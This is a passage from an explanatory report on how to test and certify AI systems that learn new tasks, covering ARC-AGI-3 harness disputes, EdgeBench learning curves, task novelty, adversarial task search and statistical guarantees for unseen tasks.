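| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* written two days after ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition. ARC Prize itself published the September figures.

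The standard harness is the same for every provider. It gives the model each new frame of the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. A provider's adapter uses the features the provider built for its own model. The adapter for Astra keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The squared score is therefore less informative than its designers intended, because models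 now differ mainly in which games they work out at all.

Astra needed roughly half as many actions as humans but cost roughly 27 times as much per game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the adapter, Astra cost less at its highest reasoning setting ($17,332) than at its lowest ($23,457).

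### One model, two learners

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. While developing the benchmark, ARC Prize worked with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness that lets a model search its own history with code. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize took this as evidence that a hand-built harness helps on familiar games but does not transfer to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder reported the same interpretation.

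The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The paper names three games that the harness builders targeted, ls20, ft09 and vc33. Since tr87 is not among them, the 97.1% may itself show transfer to a new game. bp35 is also harder than tr87, as only one in seven human players finished it, compared with half for tr87. The test does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to win, and that its failure on tr87 came from how it handled what it had seen.

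In July OpenAI complained that the official harness made its models forget. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

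The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score came from the private games, which are harder. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are still not allowed, but general settings that any customer can switch on are. He admitted that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It argues that a truly general system should win with the standard harness, which also lets testers compare providers on equal terms. OpenAI's argument is also reasonable, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking two moves earlier.

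*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% to the harness. The harness can't be the whole explanation, since Sol had much the same two harness features in July and scored 38.3% on easier games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. For this benchmark, though, ARC Prize describes features that preserve and compress the model's memory, which differs from tuning a prompt to the games.

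ARC Prize also published Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures are the best in each column and come from different settings. Changing the setting moves the score by 45 points with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter. The 61.5-point gain in the last row is surprising. If the lowest setting really produces no hidden reasoning, the adapter has none to preserve, so the gain must come mostly from how it keeps the history of the game.

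For a verifier, the two columns describe two different learners. Both used the same Astra weights, but the learning procedure A differed because it includes the harness. A claim about how fast "Astra" learns is therefore incomplete without the harness, the reasoning setting and the method of compaction (how the system shortens its history). If the provider later changes the compaction method, customers will be using a different learner under the same model name, and the old result may no longer hold.

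The harness can also affect which model scores best. In Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 points on the standard harness but scores 100% with its own adapter.

Astra learns faster with the adapter than with the standard harness, but it is also harder to inspect. With the standard harness, Astra carries information from one move to the next only in notes that a tester can read. With the adapter, it carries over reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built small libraries for individual games, such as a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. A tester can read and run these programs, so they are easier to check than hidden reasoning. Any check has to include them, because they are part of what the system has learned.

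ARC-AGI-3 scores no longer distinguish the best systems from each other when they use their own adapters, though action counts still could. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize points out, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system learns when the same action can have different results.

### Twelve hours instead of a few minutes

Human players typically spend seven or eight minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game, but many jobs take much longer to learn. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) lets agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, software engineering, theorem proving and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task on those with records. The agent can submit many solutions and gets feedback after each one, such as a score, an error message or a hint. On a task about gravitational waves,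 GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 247 scored attempts.

ByteDance ran every model three times on all 134 tasks, which gives 402 learning curves per model. Single curves were noisy. Some rose steadily, some rose early and then flattened, and some stayed flat for hours before a breakthrough. But the average of all 402 closely followed what ByteDance calls a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale. A common way to write such a curve is

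s(t) = c / (1 + (τ/t)ᵇ)

where t is the time spent, c is the ceiling, τ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the steepness. The mean R², which measures how much of the variation in the average scores the curve accounts for, was 0.998 out of a possible 1.

Averaging can produce a smooth curve that fits the formula this well from runs that look nothing like it. Suppose that every run scores 0 until a sudden breakthrough and 100 afterwards. If 20% of the runs break through within one hour, 50% within three hours and 80% within nine, the average score reaches 20, 50 and 80 at those times. The formula fits these three points exactly, with c = 100, τ = 3 and b = 1.26, and predicts an average of 85 after 12 hours, though no run ever scores 85. A company with hundreds of varied tasks could use this prediction for planning, but the owner of one warehouse robot couldn't,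 because the average doesn't show when, or whether, that robot will break through.

Predicting later performance from early results is also difficult when the curve has barely begun to rise, although *EdgeBench* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that early trajectories support such forecasts. When t is much smaller than τ, the formula is close to c(t/τ)ᵇ, so a high ceiling reached slowly looks like a low ceiling reached quickly. With b = 1, a ceiling of 100 with τ at 100 hours and a ceiling of 50 with τ at 50 hours both give a score of about 2 after two hours. After 72 hours, the scores are about 42 and 30.

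Some of the rise may also come from having more attempts. If the 247 solutions were unrelated, the best would on average score about 2.8 standard deviations above a typical one, so extra attempts alone could explain GPT-5.5's 24-point gain only if the standard deviation was nearly 9 points. ByteDance attributes the large gains to the agent breaking the problem down differently in response to feedback. A control run would allow the same number of submissions but give no feedback.

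ByteDance also claims that the speed of learning has recently doubled about every three months. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, it picked 18 tasks on which the models started with similar scores and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026, which is only enough time for fewer than three doublings. Newer models may still have better prior knowledge of what to try next, even when their starting scores are similar. A two-hour test also misses later breakthroughs.

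Because the measure is in hours, a model that runs twice as fast can make more attempts in two hours without learning more from each. Plotting the same runs against the number of submissions would show how much of the speed-up came from the extra attempts.

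## Choosing tasks that are new

Gains and learning curves are evidence of learning only if the system has not met the task before. But "new" can mean several things, depending on what the tester keeps out of the training:

| What is new | Example for the robot | What still carries over from training |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Another warehouse of a familiar type | Everything except the map |
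| The combination | A slick floor with narrow aisles, after training on each alone | How to handle each part |
| The rules | A site where bins hang from moving overhead rails | General ways of exploring |
| The partners | Another maker's robots in the same aisles | The building and the job |
| The rules, partway through | Someone waxes the floor overnight and tells nobody | Yesterday's lessons, some of them now wrong |

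Passing the test in one row is only weak evidence that a system would pass the others. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, a tester can move a familiar object or hold out whole families of tasks. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entirely new environments remained difficult for every method it compared. *METTA* (2026) claims a success rate up to about 40 points higher than other methods on held-out families, but a method can beat weak rivals and still fail often.

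A task that is new to one stage of training may also have appeared in an earlier one. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a language model to learn games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tested it on others, including Mastermind. The test games were new to that round of training, but the rules of Mastermind are widely available online, so the model had very probably read them before.

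### How varied the training has to be

Whether a system can learn a new task at all depends partly on the tasks it trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this on a problem simple enough to calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. From up to 16 examples, a transformer had to predict

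y = w · x + noise

The researchers trained it on a fixed set of M tasks and tested it on new ones. They compared it with two ideal learners. The first assumes that w is among the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. No learner can do better on the training tasks, but on a new task this one can only blend old ones. The second, ridge regression, assumes that w could be any list of numbers.

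With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner. With more, it began to outperform that learner on new tasks. The threshold was much higher, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). More data on the same tasks made the transformer behave more like the first learner below the threshold, and more like ridge regression above it.

Later research has shown that training on many tasks isn't enough if the tasks are too similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformers could learn new tasks inside the trained region but failed outside it. Above 120°, they did well in every direction, including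 those they had never trained on. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) found something similar in models that predict how an environment will respond. Training on 16 environments from a wide range worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked far better than either. A robot maker that simulates thousands of warehouses may therefore gain little from the large number if they are all based on one chain's floor plan.

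More training can undo the ability to learn. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained small transformers on artificial documents. Each document used one of D topics, and each topic was a set of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. The transformers first learned to predict each word according to how often it had already appeared in the document, which works for any topic, including new ones. But once the training text contained more words than the D × K numbers that define the topics, the transformers began to recognise topics they had memorised from training instead. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, that point is at about 16,000 words of text. After that, their predictions kept improving on the training topics but got worse on new ones.

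Cagnetta and Christensen think this reversal is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the model's size or training. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, perhaps because their transformers couldn't store that many tasks. They also found that larger models have a higher threshold, which fits this explanation.

All of these experiments used toy problems, and nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training text. The results are still a reason to repeat the test on new tasks after every training run. If a maker keeps training a robot on the same simulated warehouses, the robot could improve on every in-house test while getting worse at learning customers' sites.

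### A task is new only once

A warehouse is new to a robot only for the first test. The robot keeps notes about the site, so a second test measures what it remembers, unless the tester resets its memory to what it was before the first test. If the robot relies on a model that runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also keep records of the test and train the next version of the model on them. Erasing the robot's notes wouldn't undo that.

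Tasks can also lose their value through the maker's own decisions, even if no data leak. Suppose the maker tries 20 versions of the robot at the same 59 warehouses and releases one that passes at all of them. A version that fails at 5% of sites has only a 4.85% chance of a clean record. But if all 20 versions are that bad and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is

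1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰ ≈ 63%

Testers have three main defences. The first is to keep the tasks private, as ARC Prize does with most of its ARC-AGI-3 games. This stops developers from training on the tasks directly, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty tasks. The provider of a hosted model still receives the tasks during the test, so the tester has to trust the provider to delete them. Privacy also doesn't solve the problem of the 20 versions, because a developer can choose between versions using only their scores.

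Another defence is to generate tasks with a program, which can make a fresh set for every test. But all the tasks share the program's assumptions. A system that trains on enough of these tasks can learn those assumptions, and then each "new" task is only a new instance of a familiar type. The tester also has to check that the generated tasks make sense and have a solution.

The safest choice is to retire each task after one use. The tester can then publish the retired tasks for outsiders to inspect. But at the rates assumed earlier, 59 new warehouses would take about 535 hours for every release. Scores also become hard to compare over time, because this year's warehouses may be easier than last year's. The tester can check this by running an old version of the robot on the new set, if someone has kept a copy.

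### New partners, then new kitchens

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with a partner without prior agreement. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested it in OvercookedV2, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the team loses points for delivering the wrong dish. The agents trained on recorded games with 80 partners that had all learned to play by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules. To check that the test partners were really different, the researchers compared what both kinds of partner would do in the same situations. Their actions typically differed in more than half of the situations.

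Two of the methods tested were algorithm distillation (AD) and the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). AD imitates records of a learner improving over many episodes, so it should itself improve from one episode to the next. DPT predicts the best action from earlier experience with the partner. The average scores were:

| Agent | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
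| AD | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| DPT | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Scores stayed nearly flat over 100 episodes with the same partner, which is the clearest evidence against learning. Larger models, longer histories and direct information about the partner's actions made little difference. In a milder test, with unfamiliar partners of the kind used in training, the agents scored somewhat better but still hardly improved as they played.

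The averages are harder to interpret. One type of test partner can do the job almost alone, so a random agent paired with it scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens. The near tie in the first column also depends on one kitchen, where AD and DPT lost points and the random agent scored zero. Without that kitchen, AD averages 11.3, DPT 12.0 and the random agent 8.9. The trained agents had therefore learned something useful in training, but they didn't adapt it to the partner.

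The scores in the second column come from only two new kitchens, and the agents tested there had trained in different kitchens from the agents in the first column, so the difference between the columns doesn't show how much a new kitchen lowers an agent's score. One of the new kitchens was a training kitchen turned upside down, with the pot at the bottom instead of the top. Paired with the most capable partner there, the random agent scored 17.9, AD 3.3 and DPT 2.3, probably because the trained agents followed their old routes and got in the way. A fuller design would test the same agents with old and new partners in both old and new kitchens. Jing and colleagues also didn't test language models, which might do better.

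### Rules that change without notice

The partners in that experiment behaved the same way throughout, but *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules while the agent is working. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare. Each case lists several values, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which action gives the highest reward. Between batches of cases, the agent can make up its own cases, called probes, and see what reward each action would have given. At some point, the benchmark replaces one factor in the rule with another and reverses the effect of a second factor, without warning the agent.

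On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 8.1. The test covered eight models, but not GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude. The six models that had clearly learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. They had partly recovered by the last two batches, but were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. A robot on a newly waxed floor could hit several racks during such a drop, so a tester should report the drop and the recovery time separately from the overall average.

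Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause. Without the rule change, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points. When the change remained but agents could still see the cases they had already handled, scores rose by 9.4 points. Forcing agents to probe more raised the average number of different probes from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2 points. The researchers suspect that agents choose uninformative probes, although they didn't measure probe quality directly.

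Many agents never noticed the change. In 36.3% of the episodes where the researchers could compare an agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change, the descriptions were the same. Agents were better at noticing a replaced factor than a reversed one. Similarly, a robot might notice that a different aisle is blocked but miss that the one-way system has reversed.

These tasks are less new than they may seem. The agents know the generator's four families of rules in advance, and a changed rule always stays in the same family. Wang and colleagues also released 1,000 training tasks from the same generator alongside the 256 test tasks. If a later model trains on the training tasks and scores 90, it may have learned to expect this particular kind of change.

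### The worst tenth

A tester can score the worst tasks separately to see failures that the average hides. Suppose a system solves 92 of 100 tasks. Its worst tenth consists of the eight failures and two of the successes, so it scores 92% on average but only 20% on the worst tenth. Statisticians call this score the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It matters most to customers with unusual buildings, whose tasks may well be in that tenth.

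The 20% may also be partly or entirely bad luck. Even if every task is equally hard and the system has a 92% chance on each, the worst tenth, picked after seeing the results, will have a very low success rate. To avoid this problem, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, generate 10,000 random solvable levels of a simulated environment and run the agent ten times on each. They then select the levels with the worst results, run the agent on those again, and report only the second set of results.

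For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every level would score about 72% on the tenth of the levels where it did worst in the first round. In the second round it would score about 90% on those same levels, which shows that they weren't harder than the others. If the system learns, the tester has to erase its memory between rounds.

### Letting an adversary choose the tasks

Random sampling seldom produces rare, difficult tasks, so researchers have trained programs to look for them. The best-known method is PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Its purpose is to train agents on tasks that suit their current ability. It works as follows:

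1. The developer supplies a simulator and leaves some settings open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal.
2. A program called the adversary chooses these settings, which creates a task.
3. Two agents try the task several times. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison.
4. The method estimates the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result: regret ≈ the antagonist's best score − the protagonist's average score.
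5. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.
6. The adversary creates the next task, and the cycle repeats.

The antagonist is there to keep the tasks solvable. Here are three made-up warehouses, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Warehouse | Antagonist's best score | Robot's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide aisles, dry floor | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
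| Narrow aisles, slick floor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Packing table behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises regret chooses the slick floor, where a better robot would have succeeded. If it tried only to minimise the robot's score, it would choose the walled-off table. Every robot fails there, so we would learn nothing about this one from its failure.

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds at every task where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure are clearly separate. The theorem assumes exact minimisation, and actual training may fall well short of that.

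A tester could use the same search on a finished robot, keeping its learning procedure fixed. In each proposed warehouse, the robot would start with its memory as shipped and get five attempts before the adversary receives its score. The antagonist should get the same number of attempts. Suppose a warehouse has 40 doors, and only one opens. An antagonist that has already found the right door always succeeds, but a robot new to the warehouse that can try five doors has a 12.5% chance. The regret would be high even if the robot had searched as well as possible. For a learner, a solvable task is therefore one that some system could learn within the allowed attempts.

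### When the search finds nothing

A search can find failures that random tests miss, as Agarwal and colleagues' search for bad support images did. If a search finds a warehouse where the robot breaks an absolute safety rule, the maker's claim is false, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the robot may be safe, or the search may not have been good enough to find a failure.

A search can be poor in several ways. PAIRED's adversary gets no reward for a task at which both agents fail, so it isn't trained to find weaknesses they share. Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. Rutherford and colleagues tested two such estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation problem. One didn't correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. A search that relied on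 these estimates would spend much of its time on levels the agent had already mastered.

Regret seems to be a sound measure where researchers can calculate it. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) found that in simple grid mazes, where this is possible, a method trained on regret did far better than any other on the worst levels. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that even when regret is measured correctly, the adversary can get stuck on tasks where regret cannot be reduced any further. It then ignores other tasks on which the agent could still improve.

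A search that works well for training may also be unsuitable for testing. Rutherford and colleagues trained better agents by choosing levels according to the score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent has a lot to learn. It is zero at p = 0, so the search would skip the warehouses where the robot always fails, which are the ones a tester most needs to find.

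Any search is also limited to what its simulator can vary. If the simulator has no setting for floor friction, the adversary will never generate a slippery floor.

The tester can judge how far to trust a clean result by planting known faults in copies of the robot and running the same search on each copy. If the search finds only three of ten planted faults, it could easily have missed a real one. Even finding all ten is evidence only about the kinds of fault the tester thought to plant.

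## Statistical guarantees for tasks not yet seen

A search for hard tasks can find faults, but the maker needs a statistical guarantee to tell a customer how likely the robot is to fail at an ordinary new warehouse. The zero-failure bound for 59 clean warehouses is a simple example, but it uses only pass/fail results from warehouses that the maker kept out of training. Learning theorists have also derived guarantees from the training tasks themselves, and bounds on scores such as delivery time. Most of these results assume that the training tasks, the test tasks and the customers' tasks are all drawn independently from one task distribution.

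### Too few tasks or too few examples

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) set out the framework that much later work builds on. The learner receives n tasks, drawn at random from the task distribution, with m examples of each. From these it chooses a hypothesis space, the set of models it will search when it meets a new task. The space has to be large enough to contain a good model for most tasks, but small enough for a few examples to identify that model. In handwriting recognition, for example, straightening rotated characters helps with every character, so a learner that has worked on enough characters can restrict itself to models that do this.

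If the learner trains on too few tasks, it may choose a space that suits those tasks but not the next one. A model may also fit its examples by luck when there are too few per task.

Baxter proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every space under consideration satisfies

average best error on new tasks ≤ average best error on the training examples + ε

if the number of tasks is at least

n ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8C/δ)

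and m meets a similar condition. "Best error" means the error of the best model in the space. C is the capacity, roughly the number of noticeably different spaces that the learner could have chosen. Even if C = 1, so that the learner has no real choice, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 130,000 tasks, with at least 6,400 examples of each.

These numbers are much larger than necessary. If there were only one space and we knew the best error on each task exactly, a standard inequality for averages would require only about 150 tasks. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a learner trained on 400 Japanese characters successfully applied what it had learned to 2,600 new ones.

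When neural networks share features across tasks, each task needs fewer examples as the number of tasks grows. The number of examples needed per task is proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed per task when the right features are already known, and b measures how many sets of features are possible. If a = 50 and b = 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, ten tasks need about 1,050 examples each, while 1,000 tasks need about 60 each.

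The theorem bounds the average error across tasks, so it allows very bad results on some of them. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of such tasks. For example, if the average error is at most 5%, then at most 10% of tasks can have an error of 50% or more. The theorem also shows only that the space contains a good model, and finding that model for a new task takes further examples.

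### Bounds that depend on how far the learner moved

Baxter's bound depends on every option the learner had. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far the learner moved from its starting point, so they can be tighter when it didn't move far. In these bounds the learner doesn't settle on one model. It starts each task with a prior, a probability distribution over models, and the examples turn this into a new distribution. The outer loop learns which priors work well. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

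er ≤ (1/n) Σ êrᵢ + (1/n) Σ √[(D + Dᵢ + ln(2n·mᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1))] + √[(D + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- er is the expected loss on a new task after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- êrᵢ is the average loss on the examples of training task i, after the learner has adapted to them.
- n is the number of training tasks, and mᵢ is the number of examples of task i. Both sums run over the n tasks.
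- D measures how far the outer loop moved. The developer fixes a distribution over priors before any training, and the outer loop replaces it with another. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 if they are the same and grows as they differ.
- Dᵢ is the average divergence between the learner's distribution over models after adapting to task i and the prior it started from.
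- δ is the largest allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample of tasks and examples makes the bound false.

The last square root is the task-level term, the price of having seen only n tasks. For δ = 0.05 it has these values:

| D | 20 training tasks | 2,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.15 | 0.50 |

The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. With 20 tasks, this happens once D reaches about 31, which allows little learning. If the priors depend on adjustable numbers, each with a normal distribution, and the outer loop halves the standard deviation of each, then each number adds ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2, or about 0.32, to D. About 100 such numbers make the bound vacuous for 20 tasks, and about 12,500 do so for 2,000 tasks, but modern neural networks have far more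 weights than that.

The middle term, which covers generalisation within each task, is an even bigger problem for few-shot learning. With 20 tasks and five examples of each, it is 1.02 even if D and Dᵢ are both 0. With 2,000 tasks it rises to 1.27, because the proof needs a separate bound for every task and all the bounds must hold at once. A developer can still use the formula as a training objective, as Amit and Meir did, but it gives the customer no guarantee.

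Farid and Majumdar replaced the middle term with a measure of stability, β. This is the most the loss can change, on average over the learned starting points, when a different example replaces one of the learner's. A learner that takes only a few gradient steps has a small β, so the bound suits methods like MAML. It is tighter than earlier bounds on a toy problem and a small text-classification problem, but on larger problems it is still too loose to serve as a guarantee. Stability can also conflict with few-shot learning. A customer might want the robot to double its braking distance after a single slide, but then swapping that experience for another would change the robot's behaviour a lot, and β may be large.

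In both of these bounds, the outer loop can learn only a distribution over priors or starting points. Zakerinia and colleagues proved a bound in which it chooses the learning algorithm itself. The candidates can differ in architecture, optimiser or anything else, as long as the developer lists them and gives each a prior probability before seeing the tasks. The task-level term becomes

√[(K + ln(4√n/δ)) / (2n)]

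where K measures how far the final choice departs from those prior probabilities. If the developer picks one of ten equally likely procedures, K is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the term is 0.45 for 20 tasks and 0.05 for 2,000. Picking one of a million raises it only to 0.70 and 0.07. Whatever the choice, more examples per task leave this term unchanged, since they provide no information about which tasks will come next.

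The bound also does not need a separate guarantee for every task. With 20 tasks, five examples of each and all divergences equal to zero, its within-task term is 0.23 instead of 1.02. But with five examples per task, an average Dᵢ of 10 pushes the term above 1, so the bound is still vacuous for a learner that changes a lot in response to a few examples.

All of these theorems also assume that the examples within a task are independent draws. This is reasonable for photographs, but not for the robot's five attempts, because its second attempt depends on what happened on the first. To avoid this problem, the maker can treat a whole learning run as a single result.

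### Certificates from fresh tasks

If the maker can get tasks that played no part in training, there is a much simpler way to obtain a guarantee:

1. Freeze the learner, including its weights, its harness and the memory it ships with.
2. Draw N fresh tasks from the task distribution.
3. On each task, start from the shipped memory, let the learner adapt, and record one score, with higher numbers being worse.
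4. Sort the scores, and use one at or near the top as a limit for the next task.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works or how many weights it has. The score can be anything measurable, such as the average delivery time after five attempts or the hardest impact during them, so the method can support claims about competence and about safety during learning. But the robot has to begin at each customer's site with the memory it had in the tests, because a robot that carries notes from one customer to the next is no longer the learner that the maker certified.

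Suppose the maker tests 19 warehouses, and the slowest has an average delivery time of 3 minutes 50 seconds. The next warehouse is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being slower than all the others. The maker can therefore promise, with 95% probability, that the next warehouse's average delivery time will be at most 3 minutes 50 seconds.

That 95% is an average over the choice of both the 19 test warehouses and the next one. A maker who happens to draw 19 easy warehouses will set the limit too low. The chance that the limit covers less than 95% of all warehouses is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the chance that it covers less than 90% is about 14%. This matters little if each customer gets a certificate based on a new set of 19 tests, but it matters a great deal if 1,000 customers rely on the same 19, because a limit set too low then raises the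 risk for all of them.

The maker can instead require 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of warehouses. This takes 59 warehouses, the same number as for the zero-failure bound. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 90.

*Manifold meta-learning for reduced-complexity neural system identification* (Forgione, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) used a certificate of this kind for a system that learns to predict how a vibrating machine will move. Each task is a simulated machine with its own mass, stiffness and damping. The learner fits a neural network with 244 weights to a short record of forces and positions. Meta-learning let it search over 20 adjustable numbers instead of 244. The researchers wanted to know how much this restriction could reduce accuracy on a new machine, so they defined the score as the full network's fit minus the restricted network's fit, where a fit of 100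 is perfect.

They froze the learned restriction, simulated 1,900 new machines and sorted the 1,900 differences. Their theorem gives the position to use as

k = N · (1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))), rounded up

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, k is 1,876. With records of 500 measurements, the 1,876th difference was −1.5, so with 99% confidence the restricted network is at least 1.5 points better on at least 95% of machines. With 3,000 measurements, that difference was +2.7, so the restricted network may be up to 2.7 points worse. In both cases, the results of 100 further simulations were consistent with the limit.

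The theorem needs at least 1,060 tasks for these values of α and δ, compared with the 90 calculated above, because it rests on an inequality that covers the whole distribution of scores. Forgione and colleagues could easily generate the extra tasks with a simulator. But the certificate applies only to machines whose properties vary as they did in the simulation. For instance, it covers masses between 1 and 3 kilograms but gives no assurance about a machine of 5 kilograms.

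### Most tasks and this task

A single score per task can hide what happens within the task. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for classifiers that can give several answers. Suppose the robot must recognise five types of load at each new site from a few labelled photographs of each. When unsure, it can list two or three types and let a worker decide. This list is a prediction set, and it fails if it leaves out the correct type.

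An earlier method guaranteed that prediction sets would be right with a certain probability on average over new tasks. Such an average can hide sites where the robot nearly always fails. Park and colleagues separate three sources of error, each with its own limit:

- At a given site, the sets leave out the correct answer at most a share ε of the time.
- This holds for at least a share 1 − α of new sites, taking into account the luck in which few photographs the robot adapts to there.
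- The whole claim is true with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration tasks.

The method scores each possible answer, and the prediction set contains every answer whose score reaches a threshold. Lower thresholds produce larger sets and fewer failures. For each calibration task, the method adapts the classifier, then uses further labelled examples to find the highest threshold that keeps the failure rate below ε, with confidence 1 − α/2. It then uses these thresholds to choose a single threshold low enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at least 1 − α/2 of new tasks would have thresholds as high or higher. Each step can go wrong for a share α/2 of tasks, for a total of α. At a new site, the robot adapts to its few photographs and uses the chosen threshold unchanged.

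With ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first step needs at least 29 further labelled examples of each task, and the second needs at least 59 tasks. With only these minimum numbers, however, the threshold may be so low that the robot lists every type of load, which satisfies the guarantee but isn't useful.

Park and colleagues used much more data, typically 500 calibration tasks with 2,500 labelled examples each, and set δ to 0.00001. Their sets met the 10% limit on at least 90% of new tasks in tests on photographs, sentences and health surveys from US states. The earlier method and a simple pooling of all the calibration data failed to meet the limit that often. Another method, which used 20 extra labelled examples per class from the new task, met the limit, but its sets were larger.

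The photograph experiment shows how easily a test can depart from the theorem's assumptions. The 500 calibration tasks all came from the same 16 classes of 600 images each, so they used each image about 130 times on average. The test tasks came from 20 other classes, but the theorem covers only new combinations of the 16 calibration classes. The limit also held on the 20 other classes, which is encouraging, but the theorem did not guarantee that result.

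Even when every assumption holds, a customer can't tell whether their site is among the 10% that the guarantee doesn't cover unless someone collects evidence there.

### Choosing from 20,000 finished models

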